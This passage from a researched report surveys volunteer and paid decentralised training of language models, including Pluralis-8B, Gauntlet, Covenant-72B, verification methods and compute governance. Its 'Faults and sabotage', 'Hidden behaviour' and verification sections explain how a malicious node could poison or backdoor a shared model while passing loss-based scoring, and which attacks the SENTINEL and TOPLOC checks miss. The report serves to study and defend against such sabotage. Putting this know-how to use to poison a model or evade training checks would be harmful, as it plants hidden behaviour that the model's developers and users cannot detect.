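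Before each averaging round, nodes announced themselves in the directory and waited up to 40 seconds for the others to appear. A node whose announcement arrived late missed the round. But the average wait stayed below 20 seconds, and few nodes missed rounds for this reason.

Pluralis has since replaced the directory with a central server that it runs itself. It has also removed the separate trainers, so nodes pass results directly to one another. In September 2026, it tested this design by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens.

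### Tests with one billion parameters

To study one problem at a time, Pluralis trained a model with about one billion parameters on identical GPUs. In one test, the backward pass could run on a different replica from the forward pass. Nodes save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass, so a different replica recomputes them with different parameters.

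For example, suppose a stage outputs the product of two parameters and the correct output is 4. Replica 1 holds (2, 2.5) and outputs 5, so the error is +1. If replica 2, which holds (1.6, 2.5), runs the backward pass, it receives that error and lowers its own parameters. Its product was already 4, so the update makes its output less accurate.

When trainers chose a random replica for the backward pass, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 nats higher than when the same replica did both the forward and backward passes, which corresponds to a perplexity about 49% higher. In the Pluralis-8B run, each replica therefore performed both passes for the sequences it received.

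Unequal speeds mattered much less. In another test, the fastest replicas processed up to ten times as many sequences as the slowest, while nodes joined 87 times and left 87 times. The loss generally followed that of a run with equal speeds and no departures. Progress slowed when Pluralis added 36 nodes with long network delays, and some averaging rounds took more than four and a half minutes. Training returned to its earlier pace after seven of the new nodes failed repeatedly and left.

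Pluralis then deliberately made averaging rounds fail, with 16 replicas per stage, by having some nodes stop responding and others disconnect mid-transfer. The loss fell much more slowly while fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each round. Once the faulty nodes were gone, at about step 14,000, the loss resumed falling, from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test.

With 16 replicas, it takes three missing nodes to fall below the 85% threshold. The threshold is only a rough guide, because Pluralis estimated it from a single run in which several kinds of failure overlapped.

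### Self-termination

This result led Pluralis to remove unreliable nodes sooner. It had no direct access to volunteers' machines, so it programmed each node to monitor itself and leave the run when it detected a serious problem, such as a GPU failure, invalid values in the gradients, a lost connection or excessive memory use.

A node also had to leave if it failed two of any three consecutive averaging rounds. In the Node0 run, nodes had to leave only after two failures in a row, so a node that failed every other round could have stayed indefinitely. The new rule also applied during warm-up, so some unreliable nodes left before they contributed anything.

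A node that left could apply to rejoin and go through warm-up again. Self-termination works for nodes that run the software as intended, but a saboteur could remove the rule from their copy.

### What Pluralis could see

Pluralis had three main sources of information about volunteers' nodes.

The admission system checked each applicant's memory, connection speed and network delay, whether other nodes could reach it, and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join, from 612 internet addresses, and admitted 208 of those addresses at least once. It rejected most requests because the run was full. The company thanks 176 operators for their help but says it does not know many of them personally.

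Admitted nodes received a signed *credential*, a digital pass linking the node's identity to a cryptographic key. Nodes checked one another's credentials directly, so an outsider could not bypass admission and connect to them. Credentials expired soon after they were issued, and Pluralis could exclude a node by refusing to renew its credential. A valid credential proves that Pluralis admitted the node, but not that the node calculates correctly.

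The shared directory showed which nodes were active. Entries disappeared unless nodes kept renewing them, so a monitoring program regularly saved copies. It also checked that each node was working on its assigned stage and that reports of the loss came from authorised trainers.

Nodes reported their own GPU use, gradient sizes and success in averaging. Pluralis could partly check these reports, because trainers timed every reply and reducers recorded which parameters arrived. But a volunteer who altered the software could report normal figures while returning wrong results. Snewin calls the software check in the Node0 run "a weak form of verification".

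### How much of the run did volunteers control?

*Agora* acknowledges that the run was not decentralised and depended on certain Pluralis machines. The company ran the admission system, all the reducers and, according to its dashboard, all the trainers. It also ran the first and last stages and some of the nodes in every middle stage. The table shows the arrangement once the run was open to volunteers. Its computing figures come from steps 20,000 to 30,000.

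| Stage | Pluralis' nodes | Volunteers' nodes | Share of all rated computing power | Rated power put to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 10% | 39% |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | About 12 | 13–14% | 19–22% |
| Last | 16 | 0 | 20% | 36% |

The first and last stages together provided about 30% of the computing power. If Pluralis' nodes in the middle stages were as powerful as those at the two ends, the company supplied about 56% of the total. Its share was 92% on 19 May, when volunteers were only beginning to join, according to its public dashboard.

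Over the whole run, 330 volunteer nodes took part, and Pluralis hosted its own nodes in a data centre. Some outside accounts have exaggerated the volunteers' role. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, describes a run on thousands of GPUs "entirely outside a corporate data center".

No volunteer had the whole model, but Pluralis had all its parts because it ran nodes in every stage and saved copies of their parameters. The run therefore did not yet produce a model that no single party holds in full.

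### Final loss and efficiency

Pluralis-8B finished its 60,000-step run with a training loss of 2.41. For comparison, Pluralis trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with reliable connections. The reference model's loss was slightly lower, but its run lasted only 27,000 steps, so there is no reference result for the second half of the Pluralis-8B run or for its final loss.

The reference model also used the same compression between stages and the same sparse averaging. Comparing it with the volunteer-trained model is therefore a good test of the harm done by departures, unequal machines and failed rounds, but it cannot show how much the compression or sparse averaging reduced quality. Snewin reports that compressed models of this size can perform about as well as standard ones.

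The model could probably have reached a lower final loss. Pluralis had planned the learning-rate schedule for 154,900 steps, enough to process the whole dataset once. When training stopped, the learning rate was still above 60% of its peak, and lowering it further usually reduces the loss.

Pluralis measured efficiency as the number of tokens processed per second divided by the rated computing power of all the GPUs. By this measure, the run was about 63% as efficient as training a standard model of similar size on H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. The comparison leaves out the roughly 745 trainers, which used no GPUs, and does not measure cost.

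The middle stages used about half as much of their rated power as the first and last stages, a difference the combined figure doesn't show. This was partly deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare capacity in the middle stages to cover for volunteers who left. Network delay probably contributed too. Volunteers with the shortest delays processed an average of 98 batches per minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest, although the two groups also had different GPUs. Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference.

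### Faults and sabotage

The run shows that training can survive frequent accidental failures, but it did not test resistance to determined sabotage. When the run began, Pluralis' *Overview* described defences against malicious nodes as "not yet implemented".

The averaging was an obvious weak point. Reducers calculated a weighted average, which one Byzantine node can move to any value if nothing limits what it sends. The published algorithm sets no limit, and it weights each node by the number of sequences the node reports having processed. Some open runs use validators to score updates before applying them, but this run had none.

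Robust averaging would not have been enough, because a malicious node could also return wrong results during the forward or backward pass. Honest nodes in other stages would then use those results and compute wrong gradients. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out that such errors can grow from stage to stage, so that an honest node further along appears to be the source of the errors.

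They propose placing trusted nodes between the stages to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones. The method assumes that the first and last stages are honest and that only honest nodes take part at the start. The first assumption held in the Pluralis-8B run if the company can be trusted. In tests with models of up to four billion parameters and up to 176 nodes, the method caught most of the attacks that would have disrupted training. It missed some weaker attacks that had little effect on the loss, and a backdoor may be missed for the same reason.

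## Can strangers be paid to train a model honestly?

Payment can attract hardware to an open run, but it also gives node operators a reason to cheat. Pluralis-8B checked strangers' machines and software before admitting them, then relied on them to do the work. If an organiser pays for every update, the easiest way to earn money is to send updates without computing them. An operator could copy another node's update or register one machine under several names. The organiser therefore has to measure the work, and operators will then optimise whatever is measured, even if that doesn't improve the model.

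An organiser can score the results of the work or check the computation that produced them. Scoring results takes less compute, and the largest paid run so far relied on it.

### Scoring an update by its effect on the loss

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own digital tokens. Anyone can register a node. A *validator*, which scores the nodes' updates and decides which ones to use, tests an update $\Delta_k$ by applying a small step of it to the shared model $w_t$ and measuring how far the loss falls on some data $D$:

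$$s_k(D) = L(w_t, D) - L(w_t - \beta \Delta_k, D)$$

If a node's update lowers the loss on a random batch of text from 2.500 to 2.496, the node scores 0.004. A harmful update raises the loss and gets a negative score. The step size $\beta$ for scoring is smaller than the one used in training, because one node's update is noisier than the average of many. With larger steps, scores were more often negative and the ranking of nodes became inconsistent.

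A node's scores vary greatly from round to round even when its behaviour doesn't change, and the validator has time to test only a few nodes in each round. Within a round, however, nodes that had processed more data usually scored higher. Gauntlet therefore ranks the tested nodes against each other and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. Like a chess rating, a node's rating depends on many contests, and the node keeps that rating in rounds when the validator doesn't test it.

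### Assigned and random data

A copied update lowers the loss just as well as the original. To catch copying, Gauntlet assigns each node its own share of the training data in every round. Training usually improves a model most on the examples it has just used, so an honest node's update should score higher on its assigned data than on random data. The validator keeps a running average of these comparisons:

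$$\mu_k \leftarrow \gamma \mu_k + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\bigl(s_k(D_{\text{assigned}}) - s_k(D_{\text{random}})\bigr)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data than on the random data, and −1 if it helps less. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the node's average is 0.5. If its update scores 0.007 on the assigned data and 0.004 on the random data, the sign is +1 and the average rises to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

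A copied update does better on the copier's assigned data only about half the time, so the copier's average stays near zero. The same happens to an operator who sends one update under ten names, because each name is assigned different data.

A node that copied most of an update and trained briefly on its own data might still pass, because the formula records only which score was higher, not by how much.

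### From scores to payments

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of nodes. An update must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. Each node must also send a few of its model's parameters, which the validator compares with its own copy. The average difference, divided by the learning rate, is the *synchronisation score*.

This score is roughly the number of rounds a node has missed. Gauntlet's first run used only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so every parameter moved up or down by exactly the learning rate in each round. A node that missed one round has a score of 1, and a node fails the check if its score is above 3. Each failed check multiplies $\mu_k$ by 0.75.

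A node's final score is $\mu_k$ times its rating. If the node in the example has a rating of 30, its final score is 0.55 × 30 = 16.5. The validator subtracts the lowest score in the run from every node's score, squares the results, and divides the payment among the nodes in proportion to these squares.

| Node | Final score | Lead over the lowest | Squared | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
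| The node in the example | 16.5 | 12 | 144 | 80% |
| Second node | 10.5 | 6 | 36 | 20% |
| Third node | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the first node then fails a quick check, its score drops to 12.4 and its share to 63%.

Squaring each node's lead rewards operators for combining their hardware. Suppose a node's lead is proportional to its computing power. One node with ten GPUs then has a squared lead of 100, while ten nodes with one GPU each have squared leads totalling 10. But squaring does not discourage duplicates of a good update, since each would have the same lead; only the test on assigned data does. Subtracting the lowest score also means that a copier with a score of zero still earns something if another node's score is negative.

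None of this proves that honesty is the most profitable strategy. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) offers such a guarantee in a simpler setting, where nodes may distort their gradients for their own benefit. Its payment rule keeps a node's total gain from manipulation finite, however long training lasts. The proof does not cover language models because it applies only to convex losses, and theirs are non-convex.

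### One bad update

The validator gives equal weight to the updates from the highest-scoring nodes and ignores the rest. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may not affect the score, and that a node with a good record may send one very damaging update before its score can fall.

Gauntlet scales all updates to the same length before combining them, to limit the damage from any single update. With 15 accepted nodes, each has a fifteenth of the weight, however large its original update was. The method suits runs in which all nodes train on random shares of the same data, because honest updates then have similar lengths. In simulations without malicious nodes, scaling did not slow training. A malicious node can still choose the direction of its update, because scaling limits only the size.

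Gauntlet also depends on honest validators. Bittensor requires validators to deposit tokens, called a *stake*, which they can lose for dishonest or faulty work, and it combines the scores of several validators to set the payments. But in the version that Lidin and colleagues used, although anyone could contribute to the run, only the validator with the highest stake supplied the list of nodes whose contributions were accepted. That validator was also the only source of the saved copies of the model from which new nodes started.

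### Templar-1B

The first model trained this way was Templar-1B, with 1.2 billion parameters. Training took 20,000 rounds, each combining the updates of the 15 best nodes. The validators could test five nodes per round.

Operators received a standard training program but were free to change it. For the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in a comparison run with 15 ordinary nodes and the standard amount of data. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments led operators to process more data or improve their settings. They could not measure how much data each node used but estimated the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the comparison run used 120 billion.

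Paid strangers can train a small model about as well as a controlled cluster can. Their model, Templar-1B, and the cluster's model both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. On two other tests, Templar-1B scored 0.3 points higher on one and 0.5 points lower on the other. These scores don't show that the two training runs used the same amount of computation.

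Simulations also support the rating system. A node that processed twice as much data soon had a higher rating than a standard node, and one that had missed three rounds soon had a lower rating. The node that missed rounds would pass the synchronisation check, so the ratings catch some faults that the check misses.

### SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* describes a much larger run with Gauntlet that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model's developer, Covenant AI, has since left Bittensor and accused a co-founder of exercising too much control, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*.

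Each node needed at least eight powerful B200 data-centre GPUs. Nodes took 30 local steps per round, as in DiLoCo, but compressed their pseudo-gradients with SparseLoCo.

1. The node divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each block.
2. It rounds each of these values to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to give its position in the block.
3. It stores whatever it did not send, multiplies it by 0.95 and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called *error feedback*.

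A block then takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits uncompressed, which gives the compression factor of more than 146.

Error feedback keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a value must reach 1 to be among the 64 largest in its block, and one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round. The stored total is 0.3 in the first round, then 0.59, 0.86 and 1.11, so the node sends it in the fourth round.

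*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that, even with error feedback, DiLoCo's loss became much worse when nodes sent only a small share of their values, the largest ones. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, so information from earlier rounds survives only in what each node has stored. It reached a lower loss than DiLoCo with far less communication at all four intervals tested, from 15 to 100 local steps.

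In the Covenant-72B run, nodes computed for 20 minutes per round and then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange results. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, took 8.3 minutes per exchange.

On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. It rejected some for failing checks or for poor quality, and never accepted more than 20 in a round. At least 70 different nodes contributed over the run. The organisers kept slightly more nodes active than they needed, so that others could quickly replace any that left.

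Low participation still affected the training schedule. Around local step 80,000, the organisers realised the run would need more steps than planned to reach its token target. They stopped lowering the nodes' learning rate for 13,500 steps and then resumed. Around step 110,000, the loss and several other measures stopped improving. Reducing the outer step size from 1 to 0.65 helped, but *Covenant-72B* does not explain what caused the plateau.

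The table shows how the finished model and two others of similar size, both trained in conventional data centres, scored on tests that give no worked examples.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
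| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, despite training on fewer tokens than either. *Covenant-72B* cautions that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes and tokenisers. It hypothesises that the model's lower scores come mainly from such differences and not from the compressed exchanges. The last 14 billion training tokens came from a special mix that included instructions, mathematics and code. This final phase improved results on harder tests and slightly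 reduced them on some easier ones.

LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, so these scores are far below those of the best models in 2026. But the run shows that a paid, permissionless network can train a competent model at this scale.

### Hidden behaviour

A good final model is weak evidence that nobody planted a backdoor in it, because backdoors barely affect test scores. The random batches the validator uses to measure the loss also rarely contain the trigger. A malicious node could train on its assigned data, add a few poisoned examples, and still earn a high score. Its update would lower the loss on ordinary text, and lower it most on the assigned data, as Gauntlet requires.

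Scaling updates to a similar length would not prevent this. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, backdoors on rare inputs succeeded even though every update stayed within a size limit. Each of the roughly 17 accepted nodes has about 6% of the weight, and a node with a high rating can take part round after round, as a hospital in a small consortium can.

Honest training might erase such a backdoor, unless the attacker waits until the end of the run to insert it. By then, the attacker's long record of honest work would also make the validator more likely to accept its updates.

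### Checking pipeline stages

Gauntlet needs nodes that hold the whole model, because the validator has to apply each update to a complete copy. In a pipeline, a node holds only a few layers, and the loss also depends on every other stage. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting these nodes' pay by sampling different routes through the stages and comparing the losses. If routes through one node usually end in a higher loss, that node is probably doing poor work.

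SENTINEL's trusted verifiers instead check what the nodes send one another. They use four measures of distance to compare every intermediate result passed forward, and every gradient passed back, with a running average.

The allowed distance adjusts to recent honest behaviour. Suppose the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a range 0.2 wide, with a median of 1.0. The usual statistical rule flags any distance that differs from the median by at least 1.5 times that width, or 0.3, so it would accept 1.2 but flag 1.4. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. It bans a node after five violations, but 100 clean steps cancel one violation. It bans a node immediately for a violation 100 times over the limit.

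Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a language model with 600 million parameters, trained across 128 nodes, a quarter of them malicious. The table gives the share of malicious nodes that SENTINEL caught and the final loss with and without it.

| Attack | Caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Results replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
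| Results from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to results | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL often caught malicious nodes within about seven steps. It missed every node that reversed gradients or flipped their signs, probably because gradients from honest nodes vary in sign from one batch to the next and average close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the average as the original.

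The paper argues that undetected attacks do little harm. But a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 makes perplexity about 19% higher, which is a large difference for a language model.

False alarms matter more when nodes are paid, because a ban costs an honest operator money. When 37.5% of the nodes used a mixture of attacks, about one in six banned nodes was honest. In one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 60% of the banned nodes were honest. False alarms also increased when more than about 60% of the malicious nodes attacked at once.

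The verifiers are cheap because they need no GPU. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that one costs $0.15 an hour to rent, compared with $1.21 for a training node. Having a second node repeat every calculation would catch every attack in their comparison, but it would slow the run from about 13,000 tokens per second to 6,500.

### Why correct calculations do not match exactly

Repeating a calculation and getting a different result doesn't prove an error or a lie, because two GPUs can get different results even when both do the work correctly. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

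In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain that different types of GPU split up large calculations differently and so add numbers in different orders. When they trained the same model on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and random numbers, the parameters drifted further and further apart. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) likewise describes outputs from different GPUs as statistically equivalent but not identical. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

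If an auditor accepts results that are only close, a dishonest trainer can exploit the tolerance. In *proof-of-learning*, an earlier method, the trainer saves the model at intervals so that an auditor can repeat parts of the training and compare the parameters. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies showing that a trainer can forge this record.

One method makes the trainer's and auditor's results match exactly. The trainer calculates with extra digits and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the differences. The rest occur when two GPUs get values on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

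For each saved copy of the model, both sides also compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range of copies to search. With 20,000 saved copies, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed part of the training.

The method gave identical models on all three types of GPU. With it, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The trainer also had to store about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2, the largest model tested, at 117 million parameters. Covenant-72B is about 600 times larger. Srivastava and colleagues left distributed training to future work.

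Loss scoring can miss a node that adds poisoned examples, but exact recomputation would catch it if the organiser has specified the data. A dishonest trainer could still choose among a few rounding directions, but that gives it very little control over the model.

Cryptographic proofs would spare the auditor from repeating the training, but they are far too slow for large models. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one recent system takes 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images.

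### Fingerprints for generated answers

A node's work is much easier to check when the node only generates text, as it does in reinforcement learning. A model writes one token at a time, but a verifier that already has the text can process all the tokens at once, up to 100 times faster.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check which model a node has run. Every 32 tokens, the node records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, from which the model predicts the next token. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them less than small ones. The node compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint, about a thousandth of the size of the full layer's values.

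The verifier computes the same values and rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent, which gives their approximate size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest results from different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatches. Adding an instruction to praise tacos in every answer caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125.

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the results, so a new kind of GPU or model might cause errors. They also warn that TOPLOC may miss slight fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt, and cannot always recognise a model running at very low precision.

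A larger gap is that the fingerprint proves only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A node could generate the text with a model that needs less compute, then run the correct model over it once to get a valid fingerprint.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Strangers' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines computed the updates. The team used TOPLOC to check the strangers' work and added further checks for several ways of cheating.

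- *Using a cheaper model.* The correct model gives some of a cheaper model's words a very low probability, so the verifier looks for an unusual number of them.
- *Stopping early.* Shorter answers cost less to generate. An answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- *Choosing easy problems.* A formula based on the node's address and the training step determined which problems it received.

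Producing the fingerprints slowed nodes by about 1%, and verification usually took less than a minute. Strangers' machines did about four-fifths of the computation. But Jaghouar and colleagues still ran the training machines, the verifiers and the system that assigned the work.

These checks are also aimed at node operators who want to save money. They might not catch Blagoev and colleagues' false arithmetic, which passed a similar check for improbable words.

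### How often must a validator check?

INTELLECT-2's validators checked a random sample of submissions. A node that failed a check lost tokens and had to leave the run. Because nodes did not know which submissions would be checked, cheating could be unprofitable even if most of it went unnoticed.

Suppose a node receives a payment of 1 for each piece of work, and doing it honestly costs $c$. The validator checks a share $p$ of the work, always recognises cheating, and then withholds the payment and imposes a fine $f$. Honest work earns $1 - c$ and free cheating earns $1 - p - pf$ on average, so honesty pays better if

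$$p\,(1 + f) > c$$

If honest work costs 80% of the payment and the validator checks a tenth of the work, the fine for cheating must be more than seven times the payment. The node must deposit at least that much in advance, because otherwise an operator who is caught could avoid the fine by returning under a new name.

Fast verification makes frequent checks practical for generated text, but not for training. A validator would need eight B200 GPUs for about 20 minutes to recompute one node's contribution to a round of Covenant-72B. With only those eight GPUs, it could check about one of the 17 accepted updates in each round, or 6%. The fine for cheating would then have to be more than 12 times the payment. Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor might accept even that loss.

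Exact recomputation would also remove one benefit of paying for results. The auditor can repeat a calculation only with every setting and example the node used, and Gauntlet is designed to let operators change their settings and add data. An operator who found a better way to train would fail an exact check unless the organiser had approved the change in advance.

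## Who can oversee a training run with no single owner?

Most proposals for governing AI training rely on large data centres. In the slides for their 2025 paper, Kryś and colleagues list four properties, taken from earlier work by Sastry and others, that make computing power convenient to govern. It is detectable, because a huge data centre is hard to hide. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and estimate what they could train. It is excludable, because a government can stop someone from buying chips. It is concentrated, because few companies own enough chips to train a leading model.

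The size of training sites also makes oversight easier. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, as much as about 80,000 households, and forecasts for 2030 reached 5 gigawatts. Jack Clark pointed out in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that much AI policy assumes very few organisations can gather this much computing power. Training over the internet could make that assumption false.

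### Many sites or many owners

If one company spreads its chips over many sites, each site is harder to find, but the company is still responsible for all of them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, consider fears about such runs overstated, because only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together train a leading model. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and the cables between sites would require visible construction.

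An open run has many owners, so this reassurance applies only while such runs stay small. Kryś and colleagues expect open runs to help spread advanced capabilities, especially if companies that now publish their models stop doing so. They also worry that a model could be hard to switch off. Anyone can download a published model, but running it at scale takes expensive hardware, most of it in data centres where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran a model might leave governments no such place to intervene, although nobody had built a fully decentralised one when they wrote.

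Another concern is *compute structuring*, where a developer splits a large run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. Infrequent synchronisation makes this more practical, but Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

Opinions differ on how serious a problem decentralised training poses for oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and suggests that governments could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade. It also cites Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. That objection is weaker against rules that cover only the largest runs, which still need many specialised chips. *Position Paper*, which discusses the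 "no-off problem", argues that decentralised training would reduce the risks from leading models.

Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralisation is good. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do by other means. If open runs stay far behind the leading companies and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene.

### How far behind are internet runs?

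At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. That was about a thousandth of the estimate for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still training then, and its final total falls within that range.

Training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ is 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years.

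Epoch AI thinks that organisers can overcome slow connections, but doubts that they can gather enough chips. The world had the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the time, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of them. Many of the others were probably idle for long periods, but an open run could attract only a fraction of them.

Two earlier networks suggest how large that fraction might be. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar in scale to GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network had about $30 billion of equipment. This equipment cannot train language models, but the same money would buy a gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

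Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that open runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years, because 20³ is 8,000. Unless growth slows, internet runs would therefore reach the higher limit before catching up with the leading companies, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion that they will not catch up this decade.

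The shift to reinforcement learning could let more people contribute to training, because nodes can generate answers separately and exchange only text and scores. Kryś and colleagues note that a model may process text a thousand times for every update to its parameters. They calculate that one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so its owner could contribute to training a very large model. The forecaster Ege Erdil told Transformer that the effects of the shift were highly uncertain. Even in INTELLECT-2, the largest such run that Epoch AI had found, the organisers' own machines updated the model.

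### What compute thresholds cover

Several laws use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of a model's capabilities. For a typical large language model with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

$$C \approx 6PD$$

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Covenant-72B, this gives

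$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

For Pluralis-8B, the formula gives 2.6 × 10²², somewhat less than the 3.1 × 10²² that Pluralis reports.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission generally treats a model as *general-purpose* if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning it could cause serious harm across the EU market. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

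California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Model or threshold | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | One fifteenth |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | One fifth |
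| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | – |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 21 times |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 208 times |

Covenant-72B is large enough to count as a general-purpose model in the EU, while Pluralis-8B is not. Both are far below the other thresholds.

Counting operations can make a model trained over the internet look more capable than it is. Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as many operations as a conventional run to train an equally good model. One data centre could then match a 10²⁵-operation run of this kind with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. This extrapolates far beyond eight nodes, but a regulator should not assume that models trained with the same number of operations are equally capable.

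The organisers of an open run may not know how much compute it used in total. The Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30%. For the first paid run on Bittensor, Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that it used 100 to 200 billion tokens, so a figure of 150 billion could be off by a third. That model was much too small for the error to matter legally, but the same uncertainty in a run near 10²⁵ floating-point operations could determine which duties apply.

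### Who answers for a joint model?

The AI Act puts these duties on a model's *provider*, the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case, and its guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

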